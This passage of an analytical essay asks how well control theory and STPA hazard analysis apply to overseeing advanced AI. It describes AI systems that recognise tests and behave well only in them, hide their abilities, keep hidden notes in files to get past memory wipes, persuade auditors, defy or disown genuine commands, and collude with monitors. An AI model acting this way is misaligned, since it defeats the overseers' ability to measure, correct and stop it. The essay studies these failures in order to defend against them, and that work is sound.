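The first premise is right about how the harm arises, though nobody knows how much of it occurs outside simulations. A lender can refuse a creditworthy group for years even if its software has no bugs. Kroll and colleagues similarly note that a benchmark score measures only the AI model, which is one component, so a high score can't establish that the system around the model is safe.

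The second premise is also true. A developer trains a model, reads the ratings and test results, and trains it again, which is a feedback loop. But this proves little by itself, because a gardener trimming a hedge and a parent raising a teenager are also in feedback loops, and nobody would expect the same methods to work for both.

The argument therefore depends on the third premise. The diagnosis and repairs rely on at least five conditions, and present-day loops don't fully meet them either.

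### Can anyone eventually check the truth?

A lender learns within the term of a loan whether the borrower repaid it, and can tell that payments have stopped without understanding the borrower's finances. If it has been refusing a whole group, it can approve 100 members at random and count the defaults. Police departments have a harder time checking outcomes, because no survey finds every crime. Platforms probably have an even harder time, since viewers may not know whether an evening of videos did them any good.

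For advanced AI, the answer depends on the task. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but an overseer often wants to know something that ordinary checks rarely reveal. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists ways people could lose control of a system that contains an AI. In one, a developer accidentally rewards a model for pursuing a slightly different goal from the intended one, and none of the tests distinguish the two.

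Rare faults are also hard to find. If 15% of borrowers default, 100 trial loans will reveal the problem. But if an AI agent writes a program with a hidden flaw that one input in a billion triggers, a million random tests would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Someone who knew that input could trigger the flaw at once. This condition therefore holds for common errors in work that people can check, but not for rare or hidden ones.

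### Mistakes that people can survive

Exploration depends on the controller being able to recover from its mistakes. A lender that loses money on a bad trial loan stays in business. A platform that tests a worse ranking for a week can change it back. The harm to individuals may last much longer, as when a trial patrol leads to an arrest, but the institution survives and can learn from the result.

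Developers have so far been able to learn from their mistakes with AI too. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model within days, and the break-ins of 2026 led to investigations. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that emergency off switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, and that effective oversight may be impossible when an agent takes consequential, irreversible actions. If an agent has published a secret, for example, restoring an earlier version of the model does not make the information secret again.

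The usual way of estimating risk also fails when the harm is irreversible. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 uses, an overseer needs to see about 3,000 uses without one. That is easy to arrange for a spelling mistake, but for a catastrophe it means risking the catastrophe 3,000 times. Barrett and colleagues also describe governments and companies that relax their precautions because they have gone a long time without an accident, when they may only have been lucky.

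STPA is less affected by this problem because it doesn't estimate probabilities, and analysts can use it to search a design for failures that have never happened.

### Someone with authority to act

A police chief can change tomorrow's patrols, and a lender can move its cutoff at any time. If they leave a bad loop running, they usually lack information or a motive, not the power to stop it. AI developers have similar power over their own models, but outside evaluators mostly do not.

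Developers could lose some of this power in practice if too many people come to depend on the AI. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the controllers know that they should take a system offline but don't, because revenue, essential services or their own reputations depend on it. The same problem can arise with a profitable news feed, but it could be larger with advanced AI.

The AI might also disobey, which is a less familiar possibility. A patrol roster can't resist being replaced. Barrett and colleagues consider an AI that obeys only the commands that suit its goals, and that might even reject a genuine command by treating its sender as an impostor. They also consider an AI that refuses a command because it correctly predicts that the command would cause an accident. An overseer who can't tell a helpful refusal from a harmful one will have trouble deciding which to overrule.

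### A controller that is faster than the process

Software can update a forecast every night, while neighbourhoods and borrowers mostly change over months or years. People who oversee AI agents, by contrast, are often slower than the systems they oversee. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that highly autonomous systems typically act faster than people can react, which makes live monitoring impossible. If an agent takes ten actions a second and its supervisor needs five seconds to respond, the agent will take 50 more actions in that time.

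A developer can make the agent wait for approval, but that makes the agent less useful. Approval may also become a formality, because people tend to trust automated decisions too much, even when evidence contradicts them. The delay limit from control theory still applies, but to use it the overseer has to know how fast the problem grows.

The AI may also change how it works. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) studies AI agents that run physical equipment such as vehicles. These agents may adjust their settings, switch strategies, rearrange their components or revise their goals while the equipment is running. Engineers have standard stability proofs for several of these changes when each happens alone, but the proofs apply only if the changes are slow or infrequent enough.

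How often an agent switches strategies can determine whether a deviation grows or shrinks, even when each strategy is stable if left alone. Suppose every switch triples the deviation and every round under a settled strategy halves it. An agent that switches every round multiplies the deviation by 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, between switches, so the deviation grows. An agent that uses the same strategies but keeps each one for two rounds multiplies it by 3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so the deviation shrinks.

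Eslami and Yu mainly argue that the changes interact, so an agent could pass a separate test for each kind of change and still be unstable. The rules governing such an agent's behavior may change before an overseer has learned them.

### A process that doesn't model its controller

Present-day loops fail this condition in part, because some people already study how these systems work and adapt to them. Some borrowers pay down a credit card just before the bank reports the balance, then run it up again. Others pay a stranger to add them to a well-managed card so that its good history appears on their own credit report. Burglars can learn where patrols go, and video makers learn which titles the algorithm promotes.

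The lender can usually tolerate this because most applicants know little about the scoring model and act separately. If their scores are misleading, the lender eventually finds out from their repayments. A language model may know much more about its tests, because it can learn about them from its training text. Many copies of the same model may also respond in the same way. The experiments on reward-seeking showed that a model's behaviour can depend on what it has learned about its grader.

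Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of tests. With 100,000 tests, the developer could measure that 0.5% with a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points and still underestimate the rate in ordinary tasks by a factor of 20.

Exploration can solve this problem only if the model is unaware of the exploration. A lender can learn from random approvals because a borrower who doesn't know that a loan is part of a trial will treat it like any other. A developer can check random samples of the model's real work, or build tests from recorded tasks that are harder to recognise as tests. The developer can also look for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is unaware if the detector is unreliable.

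### STPA on an AI research assistant

Advanced AI therefore meets the five conditions when errors are common and recoverable and people can check the work. It meets them less well as AI systems become faster, more capable and more aware of their overseers. Safety engineers still have plenty to do. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tries STPA on an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company.

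The agent writes code, runs experiments and can browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The loss to prevent is the theft of the company's secret code. Mylius took the scenario from an existing sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. As safeguards, a weaker but more trusted model reviews the agent's work, human auditors inspect suspicious results, and a program wipes the agent's memory between tasks.

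Mylius worked through the steps of STPA and described possible causes for four of the unsafe actions he found:

| Unsafe action | How it could come about |
|---|---|
| The safety team shuts the agent down too late | There is pressure to finish an important project, and security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers |
| The memory wipe leaves something behind | The program has a bug, and nothing verifies that the memory has gone |
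| A human auditor approves malicious code | The agent has persuaded the auditor, and nobody checks the auditor's decision |
| The agent remembers things between tasks | It hides notes in small changes to files that it is allowed to edit |

Most of these causes involve more than the model. Tests of the agent might never reveal the first, because it depends on who wins an argument between two departments. The second is a clear case of missing feedback, because the program sends a command and continues without checking that it worked.

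The evidence that other methods would miss such causes is weaker. Mylius compared his results with the safety case sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive. He claims only that an unstructured analysis may miss these causes, and he accepts that another systematic method might find them. Neither his study nor the earlier applications of STPA to AI had a second team analyse the same system for the same amount of time without STPA.

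OpenAI's 2026 incident partly matches the first row, because the company responded late. But the delay apparently happened because its engineers misread the unauthorised traffic, not because managers wanted to finish a project, so an analyst can predict a late response without predicting its cause.

The work need not be very expensive. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if discovered early. He recommends that AI companies start with a similar trial on one threat. He also suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small steps that people can check. That would save time, but developers should be wary of asking a model to list the ways a copy of itself might escape control.

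### One human, one AI

Barrett and colleagues wanted a list of causes that analysts could reuse. They took the simplest control loop, in which a human controls a process that contains an AI, and considered how each part could fail while the system was in use. Their main discussion covers 16 scenarios:

| Part of the loop | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's way of choosing actions | 5 | Nobody has set a safety limit, because the technology moved faster than the regulators |
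| The controller's picture of the AI | 6 | The AI hides some of its ability in tests, so its safeguards are too weak |
| The AI's response to commands | 4 | The AI ranks its goals in a different order from the one its designers intended |
| The channels between them | 1 | The AI exploits the system that verifies who sent a command |

More than a third of the scenarios involve a mistaken picture of the AI, which means the controller fails the model condition. The count shouldn't carry much weight, though, because Barrett and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and the scenarios are not equally likely.

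They tried the list on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats, and found that many of the list's entries applied. That shows the list is usable, but they wrote both the list and the example. They also left out several important arrangements, including groups of AI agents, AI that modifies its own training, and systems that no single person or organisation controls. The incidents of 2026 involved several companies and many agents, so an analyst would need to extend the list to cover them.

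They write that it is "an open question" whether the approach can work for AI that surpasses people, and there can be no evidence about it yet. Their reason for hope is that analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. Barrett and colleagues note that AI may differ from people in speed, in how strongly it pursues a goal and in how widely it can deceive. Employees also have different interests and can report one another, whereas copies of one model might all make the same choice. Barrett and colleagues add that trying to draw a control structure could be useful even if it fails, because designers who can't find an effective way to control a planned system would learn that they shouldn't build it.

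### What a formal proof would need

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) wants to make formal control theory central to research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He objects that much of this research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to compare or generalise. Control theory could supply a common language and, in some cases, proofs.

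His simplest example treats training as a control problem:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + noise

yₜ = c · wₜ + noise

Here w is the list of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and u is the adjustment in each round. The output y is a measured score, such as how toxic the model's answers are, and c is how much each weight contributes to that score. If c is known, a Kalman filter, a standard method, can estimate the weights from the scores, and a second calculation gives the best adjustments. Perrier cites a theorem guaranteeing that the two together are optimal.

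The guarantee doesn't apply if the weights can drift in ways the score doesn't show. Suppose there are two weights and the score is their sum. Weights of 3 and 2 give the same score as weights of 10 and −5. A developer who sees only the score can keep the sum on target, but random noise can push the weights further apart without changing it. If the noise affects the weights independently, the developer's uncertainty about the difference between them grows without limit, and the steady filter that the theorem needs doesn't exist. To track both weights, the developer would need a second score that combined them differently.

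Real developers have almost the opposite problem, because they can read every weight in their own models exactly but lack c, an account of how those billions of weights produce behaviour. The true relation is far more complicated than a sum.

Perrier expects the objection that AI is too complex for such methods. He replies that control theorists have tools for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still give useful limits on what might happen. This is true when engineers can bound the model's error, as robust control, for example, requires. An aircraft designer can measure how much a wing varies from its specification, but nobody has a comparable bound for a language model in an unfamiliar situation. A proof also assumes a goal, so it can't settle a dispute about what the AI should do.

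Perrier's other proposal looks more useful for now. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware at the bottom to society at the top, and asks researchers to state where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others. For example, bad training data can undermine even a well-designed filter on the model's answers. Established control methods already work well in the lower layers, for tasks such as regulating voltage and allocating computing time. A government that wants a provable limit on an AI system might therefore do better to limit its computing power than to try to limit its intentions.

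### Must an overseer be as complex as the AI?

Some people think that a simpler overseer can't control a more complex AI whatever methods it uses, and they cite Ashby's law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different states something can be in, or the number of different moves it can make. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives a strong version of the law, in which complete control of a system E by a regulator R requires

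V(R) ≥ V(E)

with both varieties measured as logarithms. If this were true without exception, people could never fully control an AI that had more possible states than they did.

Ashby's own version, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is more limited. He describes a game in which a source of disturbance, D, makes a move. The regulator, R, sees it and responds, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of moves. Ashby first assumes that a given response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each outcome can then cover at most one disturbance per response. If there are nine disturbances and three responses, each outcome covers at most three disturbances, so there must be at least three different outcomes. In logarithms, the law is

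V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Ashby then relaxes the assumption. If each response can produce the same outcome for up to k different disturbances, then

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)

The extra term greatly changes the argument about AI. Suppose an AI has a million possible behaviours, and its overseer can respond in only two ways, by allowing the behaviour or by stopping the AI. Stopping the AI leads to the same outcome whatever it was doing, so k is a million. The law then requires at least 1,000,000 / (1,000,000 × 2) outcomes, or half an outcome. This rules out nothing, so even an overseer this simple could in principle prevent every harmful behaviour.

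Passive barriers work for the same reason. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing without identifying any of them. Cutting an AI off from the internet works similarly, provided the barrier has no gaps. *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment even though its only two actions are to increase or decrease its random movement.

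The law does limit precise correction. If an AI makes 1,000 kinds of error and each needs its own remedy, an overseer who knows ten remedies can correct at most ten kinds. People who want an AI to always do exactly what they would have chosen are asking for much more than people who only want to be able to stop it.

Ashby's game also makes regulation easier by letting the regulator see every disturbance before it responds and know what each response will do. An overseer with an off switch has only two choices, but choosing correctly may require understanding a plan that no human can follow. If the AI can hide what it is doing, or act before the overseer responds, having enough responses won't help. The overseer could stop everything it doesn't understand, but that might mean stopping most of what makes the AI useful.

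So the law doesn't settle whether a simpler overseer can succeed. Being able to see what the AI is doing and stop it in time matters more than matching its complexity.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues from the same law that human oversight of companies' AI agents will fail unaided but can work with better tools. It proposes that staff, with the help of tools, should be able to handle at least as many kinds of situation as the agents produce at peak times. If the agents produce 5,000 kinds and the staff can handle 100 unaided, the tools must multiply the staff's capacity by 50. Automated monitors could do this by sorting routine cases from unusual ones. But the staff must then trust the monitors, and a monitor built from the same model as the agents may share their faults or even cooperate with them.

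Ashby suggests that a regulator with fixed capacity can also succeed by discovering that the disturbances are less varied than they seem. A small team may be able to handle 5,000 kinds of situation if they have only 50 underlying causes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between what a system can do and what it will do. The paper applies this distinction to the controller, but it's equally useful for the AI. A capable AI that reliably used only a small part of its abilities would be easier to oversee than its full range suggests.

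Employers give delivery drivers set routes and bonuses instead of supervising every turn. Chin and colleagues point out that drivers with less freedom are also less able to deal with a blocked road. For AI, training serves the same purpose as the routes and bonuses, but the developer still has to find out whether it worked, which is difficult because the model may recognise the test.

### Should anyone analyse AI that doesn't exist yet?

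Kroll and colleagues agree that established safety engineering methods apply to AI, and think it wrong to assume that AI is too new for them. But they reject questions about risk from "hypothetical future inventions", especially if these distract from how harm arises in particular systems already in use. They also studied past disasters, and found that people had generally known about the danger beforehand but failed to act for organisational, political or economic reasons. A company can identify problems of this kind, such as a habit of punishing bad news, without a theory of superintelligence.

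Their objection is strong when an analysis doesn't specify a particular system. Nobody can draw a control structure for "superintelligence" without deciding who trains it, what it is connected to and who can turn it off. Work by Chin and colleagues further supports focusing on the present. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that AI far below superhuman ability can already cause people to lose some control.

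However, engineers routinely analyse aircraft and power stations before they are built, because a design is much cheaper to change than a finished machine. Mylius recommends starting STPA early for the same reason. A developer that plans to let AI agents run most of its research next year can already list the commands, the feedback and the people responsible, so the plan is specific enough to analyse.

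One of Kroll and colleagues' examples also shows the risk of applying old methods to AI too confidently. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX airliner was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal accidents followed. Likewise, a method that has worked on aircraft, loans and patrols needs new evidence before anyone relies on it for a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

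The table sorts the parts of the analysis by how well they transfer to advanced AI:

| Part of the analysis | Does it transfer? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for missing, distorted, delayed or ignored feedback | Intact | OpenAI's incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved these faults |
| Asking who may act and who must answer a warning | Intact | The answers depend on people and organisations, whatever the technology |
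| Searching a specific design for possible failures | Intact | The search doesn't require a record of past accidents |
| Independent measurement | With changes | The AI must not be able to recognise or influence the measurement |
| Exploration | With changes | It is acceptable only where people can recover from the worst result |
| Limits on actions | With changes | Software must enforce them at the AI's speed, and someone must check that the AI can't get round them |
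| The law of requisite variety | With changes | It restricts precise correction much more than simple prevention |
| Proofs of stability | Not yet, except for well-understood parts such as hardware | Nobody has reliable equations for how a model will behave in new situations |
| Estimating risk from past failures | Not for irreversible harm | The first failure may leave no chance to use what it taught |
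| Treating test results as a guide to ordinary use | Not if the AI can recognise tests | More tests of the same kind measure the wrong behaviour more precisely |
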